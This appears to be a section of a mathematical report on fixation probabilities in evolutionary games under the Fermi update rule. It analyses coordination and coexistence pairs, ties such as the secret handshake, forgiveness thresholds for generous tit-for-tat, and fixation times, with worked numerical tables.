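Tkadlec and colleagues collected these cases in a lemma for the Fermi rule, in the appendix to their study of mutation and cooperation. Their payoffs x, y, z and w are d, c, b and a here. In this report's notation, and with the conditions their proof uses, the lemma is as follows for fixed payoffs, fixed β > 0 and growing N.

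1. If b < d and a < c, then ρ = exp(−βNH + o(N)) with H = [(d − b) + (c − a)]/2.
2. If b < d and a ≥ c, then ρ = exp(−βNH + o(N)) with H = (d − b)²/(2[(d − b) + (a − c)]).
3. If b > d and (d − b) + (c − a) > 0, then ρ = exp(−βNH + o(N)) with H as in case 1.
4. If b > d and (d − b) + (c − a) ≤ 0, then ρ is at least a positive constant times 1/N.

The proof depends on which term is largest. The payoff difference is linear in the number of mutants, so it changes sign at most once. In case 1, the mutants are always at a disadvantage, so each term is larger than the one before and the last is the largest. In case 2, the terms grow until the share of mutants reaches x* and then shrink, so the largest has k close to Nx*. In case 3, the terms first shrink and then grow. Because (d − b) + (c − a) > 0, the later growth outweighs the earlier decline, so the last term is again the largest. In all three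 cases, the exponent of the largest term is βNH plus a bounded amount, and the inequalities exp(−M)/N ≤ ρ ≤ exp(−M) complete the proof.

In case 4, V is never positive, so every exponent is at most β times the largest value of R(k), which stays below a constant. Each of the sum's N terms is therefore below a constant, so the sum is at most a constant times N, and ρ is at least a constant times 1/N.

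The lemma does not cover b = d, an exact tie that can turn the exponential into a power law.

The preprint states a different condition in cases 3 and 4. It compares x + w with z + y, which here means a + d with b + c, while the proof uses the sign of (x − z) + (y − w), which is (d − b) + (c − a). Two examples show that the printed condition cannot be right. For a = 2, b = 1 and c = d = 0, the mutant is dominant, yet a + d exceeds b + c, so the printed condition selects case 3. The formula there would give H = −1.5 and a value that grows like exp(1.5βN), which cannot be a probability. For a = d = 0, b = 1 and c = 3, the printed condition selects case 4 and a bound of order 1/N, although V(1) = 1 and the true probability falls like exp(−βN).

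Even with the right condition, the bound in case 4 is loose because it allows every term to be as large as the first, when the terms actually shrink quickly. If (d − b) + (c − a) is strictly negative, the line and the tangent used above to test whether H is positive both slope downwards, so V(x) ≤ −gx, where g is the smaller of b − d and −V(1). Term k is then at most a constant times exp(−βgk). The sum of the terms therefore stays bounded as N grows, and ρ stays above a positive number that does not depend on N. If (d − b) + (c − a) is exactly zero, the terms shrink in this way from both ends towards the middle, with the same result.

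Sample and Allen proved the corresponding statement for the Moran process by splitting the sum after the first ln N terms. The first part converges to a geometric series. The second part tends to zero for a dominant mutant, or for a coexistence pair safely on the favourable side. The fixation probability in case 4 therefore tends to a positive constant rather than falling like 1/N. The weaker bound was enough for Tkadlec and colleagues, who only needed to show that some probabilities are far larger than others that fall exponentially.

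### One forgiving player among defectors

Tkadlec and colleagues apply the lemma to the repeated donation game, in which the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's behaviour. Always defect (ALLD) never cooperates. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) cooperates if the co-player cooperated in the previous round, and cooperates with probability q if the co-player defected.

Over a very long game, two GTFT players cooperate practically all the time, because their forgiveness repairs any early defection. Each earns 1 − κ per round. Against ALLD, a GTFT player cooperates in a share q of the rounds, which costs it qκ on average and gives the defector q. With GTFT as the mutant, the payoffs are

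a = 1 − κ, b = −qκ, c = q, d = 0

Two defectors earn nothing, so a lone GTFT player among defectors earns about qκ less than they do. Among other GTFT players, it earns more than a defector would as long as q < 1 − κ. Under that condition, the two strategies form a coordination pair.

Take κ = 0.5, q = 0.1 and β = 10. The payoffs are a = 0.5, b = −0.05, c = 0.1 and d = 0, so x* = 1/9 and

H = 0.05²/(2 × 0.45) ≈ 0.00278

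In a population of 100 with i GTFT players, the exact payoff difference is Δ(i) = (0.45i − 5.5)/99, which is negative for up to 12 GTFT players and positive from 13 on. The disadvantages in the first 12 states add up to 0.312. The largest term is the exponential of β times this total, or about 23. All 100 terms sum to 266, so ρ = 1/266 ≈ 0.0038.

In a population of 1,000, GTFT players earn less than defectors until there are 113 of them, and the same calculation gives ρ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. The table compares exact values with the barrier factor alone and with the approximation for coordination pairs, which includes the factor in front.

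| N | Exact ρ | Neutral value 1/N | exp(−βNH) alone | Approximation with the factor in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.142 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.145 |
| 50 | 0.0215 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.0214 |
| 100 | 0.00376 | 0.01 | 0.062 | 0.00377 |
| 200 | 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.005 | 0.0039 | 1.66 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1.65 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.001 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.66 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The exponent βNH is only 2.8 at N = 100, because each of the 12 disadvantages is small. About one GTFT mutant in 266 takes over, which is 38% of the neutral rate. The factor exp(−βNH) falls to a tenth with every 83 additional individuals, so the decline becomes drastic only when the population reaches several hundred.

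The fixation probability of a mutant that always cooperates (ALLC) also falls exponentially with population size, but with H = κ = 0.5, which is 180 times as high. At N = 100 and the same β, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻²²⁰. Estimating a fixation probability in a given population therefore requires knowing βNH, not just that the probability falls exponentially.

Assaf and Mobilia conclude that, when selection is not weak, it always opposes takeover by the mutant in a coordination pair. This is correct for the large populations for which they derived their formulas, but not in general. GTFT is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant at both N = 10 and N = 50, although β is the same in every row of the table. In these populations the barrier reduces the mutant's chance of takeover by only a moderate factor, while GTFT players gain considerably from one another once there are a few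 of them.

The barrier is much higher for a single ALLD player invading a population of 100 that otherwise plays GTFT. ALLD players earn less than GTFT players until they number 88. Their initial disadvantage is 0.4 instead of 0.05, eight times as large, so the barrier is 64 times as high, at H ≈ 0.178. The exact fixation probability follows from the ratio formula for the two directions. The payoff differences between GTFT and ALLD over all mixed populations add up to 17, so a single ALLD player is exp(−170) times as likely to take over as a single GTFT player, and its fixation probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁷.

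Assaf and Mobilia leave out self-interaction because, they say, it makes no qualitative difference. This is true of the rate of decline, but in the ALLD example the bounded terms R(k), which are part of the o(N), raise the probability by a factor of about 100.

### How much forgiveness makes the barriers equal

A more generous strategy loses more to defectors and gives them more to gain. Since (d − b) + (a − c) = qκ + 1 − κ − q = (1 − q)(1 − κ), the barrier heights are

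H = (qκ)² / [2(1 − q)(1 − κ)] for one GTFT player among ALLD

H = (1 − κ − q)² / [2(1 − q)(1 − κ)] for one ALLD player among GTFT

The denominators are the same, so the heights are equal when qκ = 1 − κ − q. Solving for q gives the threshold that Tkadlec and colleagues found:

**q\* = (1 − κ)/(1 + κ)**

Below q\*, GTFT has the lower barrier, so in a large population it is far more likely to replace ALLD than ALLD is to replace it. Above q\*, the reverse holds. At q\*, x* = 1/2 and neither strategy is risk-dominant. The threshold is lower when cooperators give up more to help: 0.82 for κ = 0.1, 0.33 for κ = 0.5 and 0.05 for κ = 0.9.

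The next table gives exact values for κ = 0.5, β = 10 and N = 100.

| q | H for GTFT mutant | H for ALLD mutant | ρ, one GTFT among ALLD | ρ, one ALLD among GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0028 | 0.178 | 0.0038 | 6 × 10⁻⁷⁷ |
| 0.2 | 0.0125 | 0.1125 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| 0.3 | 0.0321 | 0.0571 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| 0.4 | 0.0667 | 0.0167 | 4 × 10⁻³² | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Raising q from 0.1 to 0.2 makes GTFT about 30,000 times less likely to take over a population of defectors and makes a GTFT population easier for a defector to invade. Both probabilities are below the neutral value of 0.01 in every row.

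The threshold comes from comparing exponential rates, so it is exact only in the limit of large N. In a finite population, the two fixation probabilities are equal when the payoff differences over all mixed populations add up to zero. With the GTFT payoffs, this condition is N[1 − κ − q(1 + κ)]/2 = 1 − κ, and its solution is

q = q\* × (1 − 2/N)

For N = 100 and κ = 0.5, the two strategies are therefore equally likely to replace each other at q = 0.327 instead of 0.333. At q\*, the two probabilities fall at the same rate, but ALLD is exp(β(1 − κ)) times as likely to take over as GTFT. With these values, that ratio is 148 at every population size.

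## When does the probability fall only as a power of population size?

The probability falls exponentially with N only if mutants have a payoff disadvantage that adds up over a number of states proportional to N. If mutants earn exactly as much against residents as residents earn against each other (b = d), a case the lemma excludes, they may have neither this disadvantage nor a lasting advantage at the start.

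Exact ties are common in repeated games because two strategies can differ only in how they respond to behaviour that neither shows. Ties also occur when mutants treat residents as residents treat each other and behave differently only towards other mutants. If payoffs were arbitrary numbers, exact ties would almost never occur.

### All four payoffs equal

If a = b = c = d, the mutant is neutral, and ρ = 1/N exactly at every intensity of selection.

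In a very long game without mistakes, ALLC and GTFT players all earn 1 − κ per round, because GTFT defects only in response to a defection and ALLC never defects. An ALLC mutant in a GTFT population is therefore neutral, as is a GTFT mutant in an ALLC population, and Tkadlec and colleagues set the fixation probability to 1/N in both cases.

In a population of 1,000, this is about 60 billion times the probability that the GTFT player in the earlier example takes over from ALLD. Because 1/N is much larger than exponentially small probabilities, neutral steps are important routes from one strategy to another.

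### Ties against both kinds of co-player

Suppose that a = c and b = d, but a and d differ. Everyone earns a from an A co-player and d from a B co-player, whichever strategy they play. For example, when cooperators give up nothing to cooperate (κ = 0), everyone who meets a cooperator gains 1 and everyone who meets a defector gains nothing.

The two strategies would always earn the same if individuals also played against themselves. Since they don't, an A player has one A co-player fewer and one B co-player more than a B player has. The payoff difference is therefore

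Δ(i) = (d − a)/(N − 1)

It is the same in every state, so the closed form for a constant difference applies. Writing λ = β(d − a),

ρ = [1 − exp(−λ/(N − 1))] / [1 − exp(−λN/(N − 1))]

For large N, the numerator is close to λ/N and the denominator is close to 1 − exp(−λ), which gives

**ρ ≈ (1/N) × λ/(1 − exp(−λ))**

The probability scales with the same power of N as for a neutral mutant, but the constant multiplying that power can be far from 1. With β = 10, a cost-free cooperator among defectors has λ = −10 and a constant of 0.00045. In a population of 100, its exact probability of taking over is 4.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 1/2,300 of the neutral value. A defector among cost-free cooperators has λ = 10 and is about ten times as likely to take over as a neutral mutant.

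The advantage of a single step shrinks like 1/N, but takeover requires about N steps, so the total effect stays the same as the population grows. Chalub and Souza (2014), in *Fixation in large populations*, call a process "balanced" when N times the strength of selection in a single state neither vanishes nor grows without limit. This tie is balanced in that sense at any fixed β.

### A gain only among other mutants

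If b = d and a > c, mutants do as well as residents while they are rare and better once they meet each other. With b = d, the first k payoff differences add up to

[(a − c)k(k + 1)/2 − (a − d)k] / (N − 1)

When k is of the order of √N, the part with k² is of constant size and the parts with k have shrunk to the order of 1/√N. Dropping the smaller parts from the exact formula leaves

1/ρ ≈ Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} exp(−β(a − c)k²/(2N))

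These terms follow the right half of a bell curve that has its peak at k = 0. Replacing the sum by the area under the half-curve gives √(πN/(2β(a − c))), and therefore

**ρ ≈ √(2β(a − c)/(πN))**

The exponent of one half comes from an early phase in which selection hardly acts. When there are k mutants, their payoff advantage is about (a − c)k/N, and its accumulated effect becomes noticeable only once k reaches about √(N/(β(a − c))). Until then the mutants spread or disappear almost entirely by chance. A single neutral mutant has probability 1/m of growing to m individuals before dying out. Here m is of order √N, so the chance of getting through this phase is of order 1/√N. Mutants that get through have a good chance of taking over, because their advantage grows as they spread.

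The approximation improves if it keeps the terms of constant size. Replacing the sum by an area leaves out 1/2, and *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* contains a proof that, for a bell-curve sum over all k from zero upwards, the remaining error is smaller than any power of 1/N. The parts with k that were dropped above contribute (a − d)/(a − c) − 1/2. Together these give

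1/ρ ≈ √(πN/(2β(a − c))) + (a − d)/(a − c)

For a = 1, b = c = d = 0, β = 1 and N = 100, the simple formula gives 0.080, the corrected one 0.0739 and the exact sum 0.0742.

The same law appears in population genetics for recessive alleles, gene variants that help only individuals who carry two copies. While such an allele is rare, its carriers almost always have a single copy, so selection barely acts on it. *Selective sweeps for recessive alleles and for other modes of dominance* (2010) gives the fixation probability of a new recessive allele with advantage s as √(2s/(πN)) and traces the formula to Motoo Kimura's 1962 work. This is the formula above with s in place of β(a − c), although N there counts individuals with two gene copies each. The derivation treats the allele's share as continuous and, as the paper notes, does not prove the same limit for a single copy in a Wright-Fisher population.

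### The secret handshake

Arthur Robson described a mutant of this kind in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). He considered games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, where the population is stuck at one that gives a lower payoff than another. The mutant carries a signal that doesn't itself reduce its payoff, and it can see whether its opponent carries the signal too. It plays the higher-payoff strategy against opponents that do and the residents' strategy against the rest. This became known as the "secret handshake".

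Wiseman and Yilankaya, in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, carried the idea over to a population that always defects. Their mutants cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. If the signal is free, a meeting between a mutant and a resident has the same result as a meeting between two residents. The payoffs in the donation game are

a = 1 − κ, b = c = d = 0

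The tie is exact, and (a − d)/(a − c) = 1. With κ = 0.5 and β = 10, a single handshaker takes over a population of 100 defectors with probability 0.15, one of 1,000 with probability 0.053 and one of 10,000 with probability 0.018, which are 15, 53 and 175 times the neutral probabilities. A GTFT player loses a little payoff in every game against a defector because it sometimes forgives. As a result, the handshaker is 40 times as likely to take over as a GTFT player with q = 0.1 at N = 100, and about three trillion times as likely at N = 1,000.

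Recognition has a similar effect in the stag hunt used earlier (a = 4, b = 1, c = 3, d = 2). If cooperators recognise each other and defect against everyone else, b and c both become 2. With N = 20 and β = 1, this raises a single cooperator's fixation probability from 0.0004 to 0.20.

The signal protects its users against ordinary defectors but not against defectors that copy it. With κ = 0.5 and β = 10, a defector without the signal takes over a population of 100 handshakers with probability 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁸. A defector with the signal receives cooperation from every handshaker without cooperating in return, so it dominates them and takes over a large population with probability about 0.99.

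### The other ties

A tie changes the power of N only if it flattens the barrier function where that function is highest. The tie b = d flattens the function at the start, and a = c flattens it at the end. If the highest point is elsewhere, the probability scales with N as it would without the tie.

The entries for a = c and b < d follow from the ratio of the two fixation probabilities. Swapping A and B gives the case with the square-root law, and multiplying by the ratio adds the exponential factor.

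| Payoffs | ρ in a large population | Dependence on N |
|---|---|---|
| a = b = c = d | 1/N (exact) | power law, 1/N |
| a = c, b = d, a ≠ d | (1/N) × λ/(1 − exp(−λ)), with λ = β(d − a) | power law, 1/N |
| b = d, a > c | √(2β(a − c)/(πN)) | power law, 1/√N |
| b = d, a < c | [1 − exp(−β(c − a))] × exp(−βN(c − a)/2 − β(a − d)) | exponential |
| a = c, b > d | 1 − exp(−β(b − d)) | constant |
| a = c, b < d | √(2β(d − b)/(πN)) × exp(−βN(d − b)/2 + β(d − a)) | exponential, with a factor 1/√N |
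| b − d = c − a > 0 | [1 − exp(−β(b − d))] / [1 + exp(β(a − d))] | constant |
| d − b = a − c > 0 | a constant times exp(−βN(d − b)/4)/√N | exponential, with a factor 1/√N |

In the last two rows, the mutant's total advantage over all mutant shares equals its total disadvantage, so V(1) = 0. The two strategies have unequal payoffs at both ends of that range.

Antal and Scheuring found the same powers for the Moran process. They describe the 1/√N law as an intermediate case. With a slight disadvantage against residents, the mutant forms a coordination pair with them and its probability of taking over is exponentially small, while with a slight advantage it is dominant and the probability is constant. Their summary table misclassifies some of the ties. It lists a mutant with a = c and b > d as exponentially unlikely to take over, while their text correctly gives it the same constant probability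 as a dominant mutant. They also treat the double tie a = c, b = d as neutral in the limit, which gives the right power of N but not the right constant.

### How small a difference breaks a tie

Suppose that the mutant earns slightly less than residents while it is rare, so that b = d − δ with a small positive δ, and still gains a − c > 0 among its own kind. This is a coordination pair with barrier height

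H = δ²/(2(a − c + δ)) ≈ δ²/(2(a − c))

The exponential factor exp(−βNH) is close to 1 as long as βNH is well below 1. It takes over near

**N ≈ 2(a − c)/(βδ²)**

With δ = 0.01, a − c = 1 and β = 1, the crossover population size is about 20,000. Below that size, the mutants start to earn more once they reach a modest number, which they often do by chance. Halving δ quadruples the crossover size.

The change is gradual. Chalub and Souza derived a formula for coordination pairs in terms of the normal distribution, which also holds when the threshold share x* is close to zero. For a single mutant it becomes

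ρ ≈ √(βG/(2πN)) × exp(−z²/2)/Φ(z), with G = a − c + δ and z = δ√(βN/G)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At δ = 0, Φ(z) is one half and the formula reduces to the square-root law. When z is large, Φ(z) is close to 1 and the factor in front is the same as for an ordinary coordination pair.

In the example with δ = 0.01, the fixation probability is half its tied value at a population of about 5,400. At 20,000, it is a fifth of the tied value (0.0011 instead of 0.0056), and at 200,000, it is 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 0.0018.

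The formula also covers a small advantage, for which δ and z are negative. The probability then follows the square-root law in small populations and levels off at about β|δ| in large ones. For an advantage of 0.01, it levels off at about 0.01, which the square-root law gives near N = 6,400.

A disadvantage that persists at every mutant share has a much stronger effect. If a mutant would be neutral but for a constant loss of δ, the denominator of the closed form for a constant difference grows like exp(βδN), and the fixation probability starts to fall exponentially near **N ≈ 1/(βδ)**. For δ = 0.01 and β = 1, this is a population of 100 instead of 20,000. At N = 20,000, the fixation probability is about 10⁻⁸⁹. The effect is stronger because the constant loss accumulates over all N − 1 mixed states, whereas a mutant that gains among its own kind accumulates losses only until its share reaches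 x* ≈ δ/(a − c), and these losses shrink as its share approaches x*.

In population genetics, *Role of epistasis on the fixation probability of a non-mutator* (2016) applies the constant case to mutators, which are alleles that raise the mutation rate. Mutators behave like harmful alleles in a population where beneficial mutations have no effect.

### Signals, complexity costs and errors

The secret handshake is an exact tie only if signalling doesn't reduce the handshaker's payoff. If it reduces that payoff by δ in every game, the payoffs become a = 1 − κ − δ, b = −δ and c = d = 0. The next table uses κ = 0.5 and β = 10, for which the crossover size is 0.1/δ².

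| N | Free signal | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.01 | Neutral value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0011 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.00001 |

A cost of 0.01 has little effect on the handshaker's chance of taking over a population of 100, but it makes takeover practically impossible in a population of 100,000. With a cost of 0.001, the handshaker is still about 100 times as likely as a neutral mutant to take over a population of 100,000.

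Signals made of moves in the game usually lower a player's payoff. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, strategies trained for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma came to recognise copies of themselves through early defections. This handshake requires at least one defection, and selection favoured using as few as possible.

Among residents that always defect, the signal must instead be an act of cooperation. TFT effectively sends this signal by cooperating in the first round. Against ALLD, it loses κ once and then defects for the rest of the game. In a game of 100 rounds with κ = 0.5, this loss averages 0.005 per round. At β = 10, the probability changes from power-law to exponential decay near N = 4,000. Longer games spread the loss over more rounds, so the crossover population size grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

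Some models also reduce the payoffs of complicated strategies to reflect the effort of remembering and responding to a co-player. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) studies the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with such a complexity cost. Between ALLC and GTFT, even a tiny cost matters because it applies at every mutant share. Suppose GTFT players lose 0.001 per round and ALLC players lose nothing. With β = 10 and N = 1,000, a single ALLC player takes over a GTFT population with probability 0.01, ten times the neutral value. A single GTFT player takes over an ALLC population with probability 4.6 × 10⁻⁷.

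Errors in play break the same tie, but the direction depends on how forgiving GTFT is. Suppose that each intended move turns into its opposite with probability ε. Putting this into the payoff formula that Tkadlec and colleagues use for infinitely long games gives, for an ALLC mutant among GTFT residents,

b − d = εr(r − κ)/(1 − r)

a − c = −κεr

where r = (1 − q)(1 − 2ε). The second difference is negative for any q < 1 and ε below one half, so ALLC does worse than GTFT once ALLC is common. The first can have either sign. If GTFT rarely forgives, an accidental defection between two residents sets off a long run of retaliation. An ALLC mutant ends such a run at once, and while it is rare it earns more than the residents do.

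With κ = 0.5, β = 10, q = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, a single ALLC player takes over a population of 100 GTFT players with probability 0.24 instead of 0.01. If GTFT forgives more readily, with q = 0.6, runs of retaliation are short and ALLC earns less than GTFT whatever its share of the population. Its fixation probability in a population of 1,000 is then about 3 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 0.001. As the error rate approaches zero, the value of q above which ALLC's fixation probability falls exponentially with population size, rather than staying constant, approaches (1 − κ)/(1 + κ). This is the same threshold q\* at which GTFT and ALLD have equal barriers.

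## Can a mutant spread without taking over?

A mutant can gain a lasting share of the population and still have almost no chance of eliminating the residents if the two strategies form a coexistence pair. In such a pair, selection favors mutants when they are rare and opposes them when they are common. An example is an ALLC player among GTFT players who make mistakes and rarely forgive.

### The first few mutants

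A single mutant's establishment probability is its chance of reaching some fixed positive share of the population. This probability depends on what happens to the first few mutants. In a large population, they interact almost only with residents, so their payoff advantage is close to b − d. They also rarely compare payoffs with one another. Their lineages therefore grow or die out almost independently.

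The next event in a lineage is either that a resident copies the mutant, with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(b − d))), or that the mutant copies a resident, with probability 1 − p. Let η be the probability that the lineage dies out. If the mutant copies a resident, the lineage ends at once. If a resident copies the mutant, there are two lineages, and both have to die out. Therefore

η = (1 − p) + pη²

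The solutions are η = 1 and η = (1 − p)/p = exp(−β(b − d)). The smaller one is the extinction probability, so for b > d

**establishment probability → 1 − exp(−β(b − d))**

For b ≤ d, the smaller solution is 1, and the establishment probability tends to zero as N grows. For b > d, a group of m initial mutants fails to establish only if all m lineages die out, so it succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−βm(b − d)). With β = 1 and b − d = 0.1, this probability is 0.095 for one mutant and 0.95 for a group of 30.

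For a dominant mutant, the probability of establishing itself has the same limit as the fixation probability, because a dominant mutant that survives while it is rare almost always takes over. For a neutral mutant, the two probabilities differ only by a constant factor. It reaches a share x of the population with probability 1/(xN), so it is ten times as likely to reach a tenth of the population as to take over. A mutant can have a good chance of establishing itself and an exponentially small chance of taking over only in a coexistence pair.

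### Established but unable to take over

Take a = 1, b = 3, c = 2 and d = 1, with β = 1. A lone A player earns 2 more than the B players around it, and a lone B player earns 1 more than the A players around it. In a large population, the two strategies earn the same when two thirds of the population play A.

A single A player among B players establishes itself with probability 1 − e⁻² ≈ 0.86, and a single B player among A players with probability 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63. The fixation probabilities differ much more, because the payoff differences over all mixed populations add up to N/2, which makes A exactly exp(N/2) times as likely to replace B as B is to replace A. A has no barrier, so its fixation probability also tends to 0.86, and B's is therefore of order exp(−N/2).

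| N | One A takes over | One B takes over | Mean steps to takeover, if it happens | Same for a neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.853 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2,300 | 722 |
| 100 | 0.863 | 1.7 × 10⁻²² | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 19,602 |

The threshold for counting a mutant as established has little effect on the probability of establishment, as long as it is not too high. Starting from a single player in a population of 100, strategy B reaches half the population at some point with probability 0.62. For large N, the probability that it reaches 80% is of order exp(−0.16N).

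The barrier function also shows how long the mixture lasts. With A as the mutant, V(x) = −2x + 1.5x², which is lowest at the balance point x* = 2/3, where it equals −2/3. To become all A, the population has to climb from there to V(1) = −1/2, a height of 1/6. To become all B, it has to climb to V(0) = 0, a height of 2/3. The mixture therefore lasts for a time of order exp(N/6) and almost always ends with everyone playing A. For any coexistence pair, the exponent is βN times the smaller of

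(c − a)² / (2[(b − d) + (c − a)]) and (b − d)² / (2[(b − d) + (c − a)])

In a population of 100, each individual would have to reconsider its strategy about 26 million times, on average, before A took over. A fixation probability of 0.86 therefore gives little idea of what an observer would see. For this reason, Traulsen and Hauert call fixation probabilities "only of limited interest" in coexistence games.

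In the limit of infinitely strong selection, the mixture of strategies lasts forever. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) notes that the time to fixation diverges in this limit, although A's fixation probability still formally tends to 1 if the balance point lies above half the population, and to 0 otherwise.

### What large-deviation theory adds

The exact formulas for fixation times are double sums, from which it is hard to see how the population behaves before fixation. Assaf and Mobilia used their WKB approximation to describe this mixed state. After a short initial period, the number of mutants follows a distribution that keeps its shape while the probability of having reached one of the two uniform states slowly rises. The remaining waiting time is then close to exponential, so a mixture that has already lasted a long time is expected to last about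 as much longer as a newer one.

Under the Fermi rule, the distribution is centred on Nx\* and has a standard deviation of about √(N/(β[(b − d) + (c − a)])). In the example with N = 100, the centre is about 67 A players and the standard deviation is about 6, so takeover by A requires a fluctuation of almost six standard deviations.

Assaf and Mobilia also calculated the factor in front of the exponential, which grows like √N. Without this factor, the estimate for N = 100 is exp(N/6), or 17 million steps, while the actual number is about 150 times larger.

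Their "conditional" fixation times are the inverses of the rates at which the mixture ends in each of the two ways. In the example, these times are of order exp(N/6) for A and exp(2N/3) for B, so B takes over at a lower rate. But when B does take over, it needs no longer on average than A does, because A would probably have taken over before a much later takeover by B could occur.

The paper's printed ratio of the two exit probabilities under the Fermi rule also omits a factor. It compares how often a single B player is left with how often a single A player is left, but not how likely each is to switch strategy. This omission makes the ratio too small by a factor of 2.3 in the example but does not affect the exponent.

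The diffusion approximation treats the mutants' share as continuous and its fluctuations as Gaussian. The same work shows that, for coordination games under the Moran process, the approximation's errors in the fixation probability become exponentially large once the intensity of selection exceeds about N^(−1/3). The Fermi rule is an exception because a simplified version of the approximation happens to give the right exponent.

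### The snowdrift game revisited

In a snowdrift game with 20 individuals, Traulsen and colleagues found a plateau where 5 initial cooperators were about as likely to take over as 15. The mixed state explains this plateau. From either starting point, the population usually reaches the same mixture before one strategy takes over, so the initial number of cooperators hardly affects which strategy does.

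In their later paper, Traulsen and colleagues used a snowdrift game with a = 0.75, b = 0.5, c = 1 and d = 0, which also has its balance point at two thirds. Their formula gives the fixation time reported earlier for β = 1, 6 × 10⁹ steps. For β = 3, it gives only about 2 × 10²⁶ steps, not the reported 10⁴², which would require β close to 5. The time still grows by a factor of more than 100 million for each unit of β.

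They also simulated how long a single defector took to replace cooperators when it succeeded. The times clustered around their mean in the Prisoner's Dilemma but varied enormously in the snowdrift game. They concluded that the mean may have no predictive value in the snowdrift game, which is too strong for a long-lived mixture. If the waiting time is exponential, the mean determines the whole distribution. It is still a poor forecast for any single run, since about one run in ten ends within a tenth of the mean and one in twenty lasts more than three times the mean.

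### How long takeover takes for other pairs

Most mutants disappear quickly, so the average time until a population is uniform again is much shorter than the average time a successful mutant needs to take over. For a neutral mutant in a population of 100, these times are about 1,000 and 19,600 steps. In a population of size N, a successful neutral mutant takes 2(N − 1)² steps on average. Altrock and Traulsen give 2N(N − 1) because they let individuals draw themselves as role models.

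Antal and Scheuring worked out how the mean time to takeover, given that takeover happens, grows with population size. They used the Moran process, but the time grows with the same powers of population size under the Fermi rule.

| Pair | Steps to takeover, if it happens |
|---|---|
| One strategy dominates | N ln N |
| Coordination | N ln N |
| One tie (a = c or b = d) | N^(3/2) |
| Both ties (a = c and b = d) | N² |
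| Coexistence | √N times an exponential in N |

Once a dominant mutant has survived its first steps, its numbers multiply by a roughly constant factor every N steps. It takes about ln N periods of N steps to reach a sizeable share of the population, and about ln N more to eliminate the last residents. With a tie, part of the process depends on chance. Growing to k mutants by chance takes about k periods of N steps, where k is of order √N with one tie and N with two ties.

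In coordination pairs, takeovers are rare but fast. Mutants tend to lose ground while their share is below the threshold x\*, so those that succeed usually do so through a short run of luck. With the earlier payoffs and a population of 1,000, GTFT almost never replaces ALLD, but when it does, it takes less time than a neutral mutant would.

Antal and Scheuring also proved that a single A among B players and a single B among A players take the same mean time to take over, whatever the payoffs. Every path on which A spreads from one player to N − 1 and then to all N has a counterpart of the same length on which a single B takes over. The counterpart retraces the steps from N − 1 A players back to one, and then the last A player is lost. Between each pair of neighbouring states, the first path has one more upward than downward step, and the counterpart has one more downward than upward step.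 Their probabilities therefore differ by a factor that is the same for every such pair of paths, so the factor affects how often takeover occurs but not how long it takes. In the example above, B is e⁵⁰ times less likely than A to take over a population of 100, yet both need 2.6 billion steps on average when they succeed.

A mutant with a payoff advantage can take longer to take over than a neutral one. Altrock and Traulsen showed that under weak selection, the mean time to takeover depends on the payoffs only through a − b − c + d. If a mutant is always better but its advantage shrinks as it spreads, this quantity is negative, which makes successful takeovers slower. The effect is small, adding about 3% to the neutral time for N = 100, β = 0.01 and a − b − c + d = −1. With stronger selection, a mutant that is always better takes over faster than a neutral one.

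### Opposed when rare but favoured to take over

A mutant can also earn less than the residents while it is rare and still have a fixation probability above 1/N, as GTFT does against ALLD in a population of 50 with the earlier payoffs. Taylor and colleagues classified pairs of strategies, A and B, by four yes-or-no questions: whether a single A player earns more than the B players around it, whether a single B player earns more than the A players around it, whether A's fixation probability is above 1/N, and whether B's is.

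Only 8 of the 16 possible sets of answers can occur if there are no exact ties, or 5 if sets that differ only in the strategies' names are counted as one. For the Fermi rule, this restriction comes from the N terms that sum to 1/ρ, where ρ is the fixation probability of a single A player. A's fixation probability is above 1/N if the average of these terms is smaller than the first term, which equals 1, and B's is above 1/N if the average is smaller than the last term.

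- If A has the advantage at both ends, the terms shrink all the way. The first is the largest and the last the smallest, so selection favours takeover by A and opposes takeover by B.
- If each strategy has the advantage when rare, the terms first shrink and then grow. The largest is at one of the ends, so selection favours takeover by at least one strategy.
- If neither has the advantage when rare, the terms first grow and then shrink. The smallest is at one of the ends, so selection opposes takeover by at least one strategy.

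| Earns more when rare | Fixation probability above 1/N | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A always earns 0.1 more |
| A and B | A | a = 1, b = 3, c = 2, d = 1, with β = 1 and N = 100 |
| A and B | A and B | a = 3, b = 2, c = 4, d = 1, with β = 1 and N = 100 |
| neither | A | A is GTFT and B is ALLD, with κ = 0.5, q = 0.1, β = 10 and N = 50 |
| neither | neither | the same strategies with N = 100 |

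For fixed payoffs and a fixed β, the cases in the third and fourth rows no longer occur in large populations, because the fixation probability becomes exponentially small for at least one strategy in a coexistence pair and for both in a coordination pair. The example in the third row is an exception because b − d and c − a are exactly equal.

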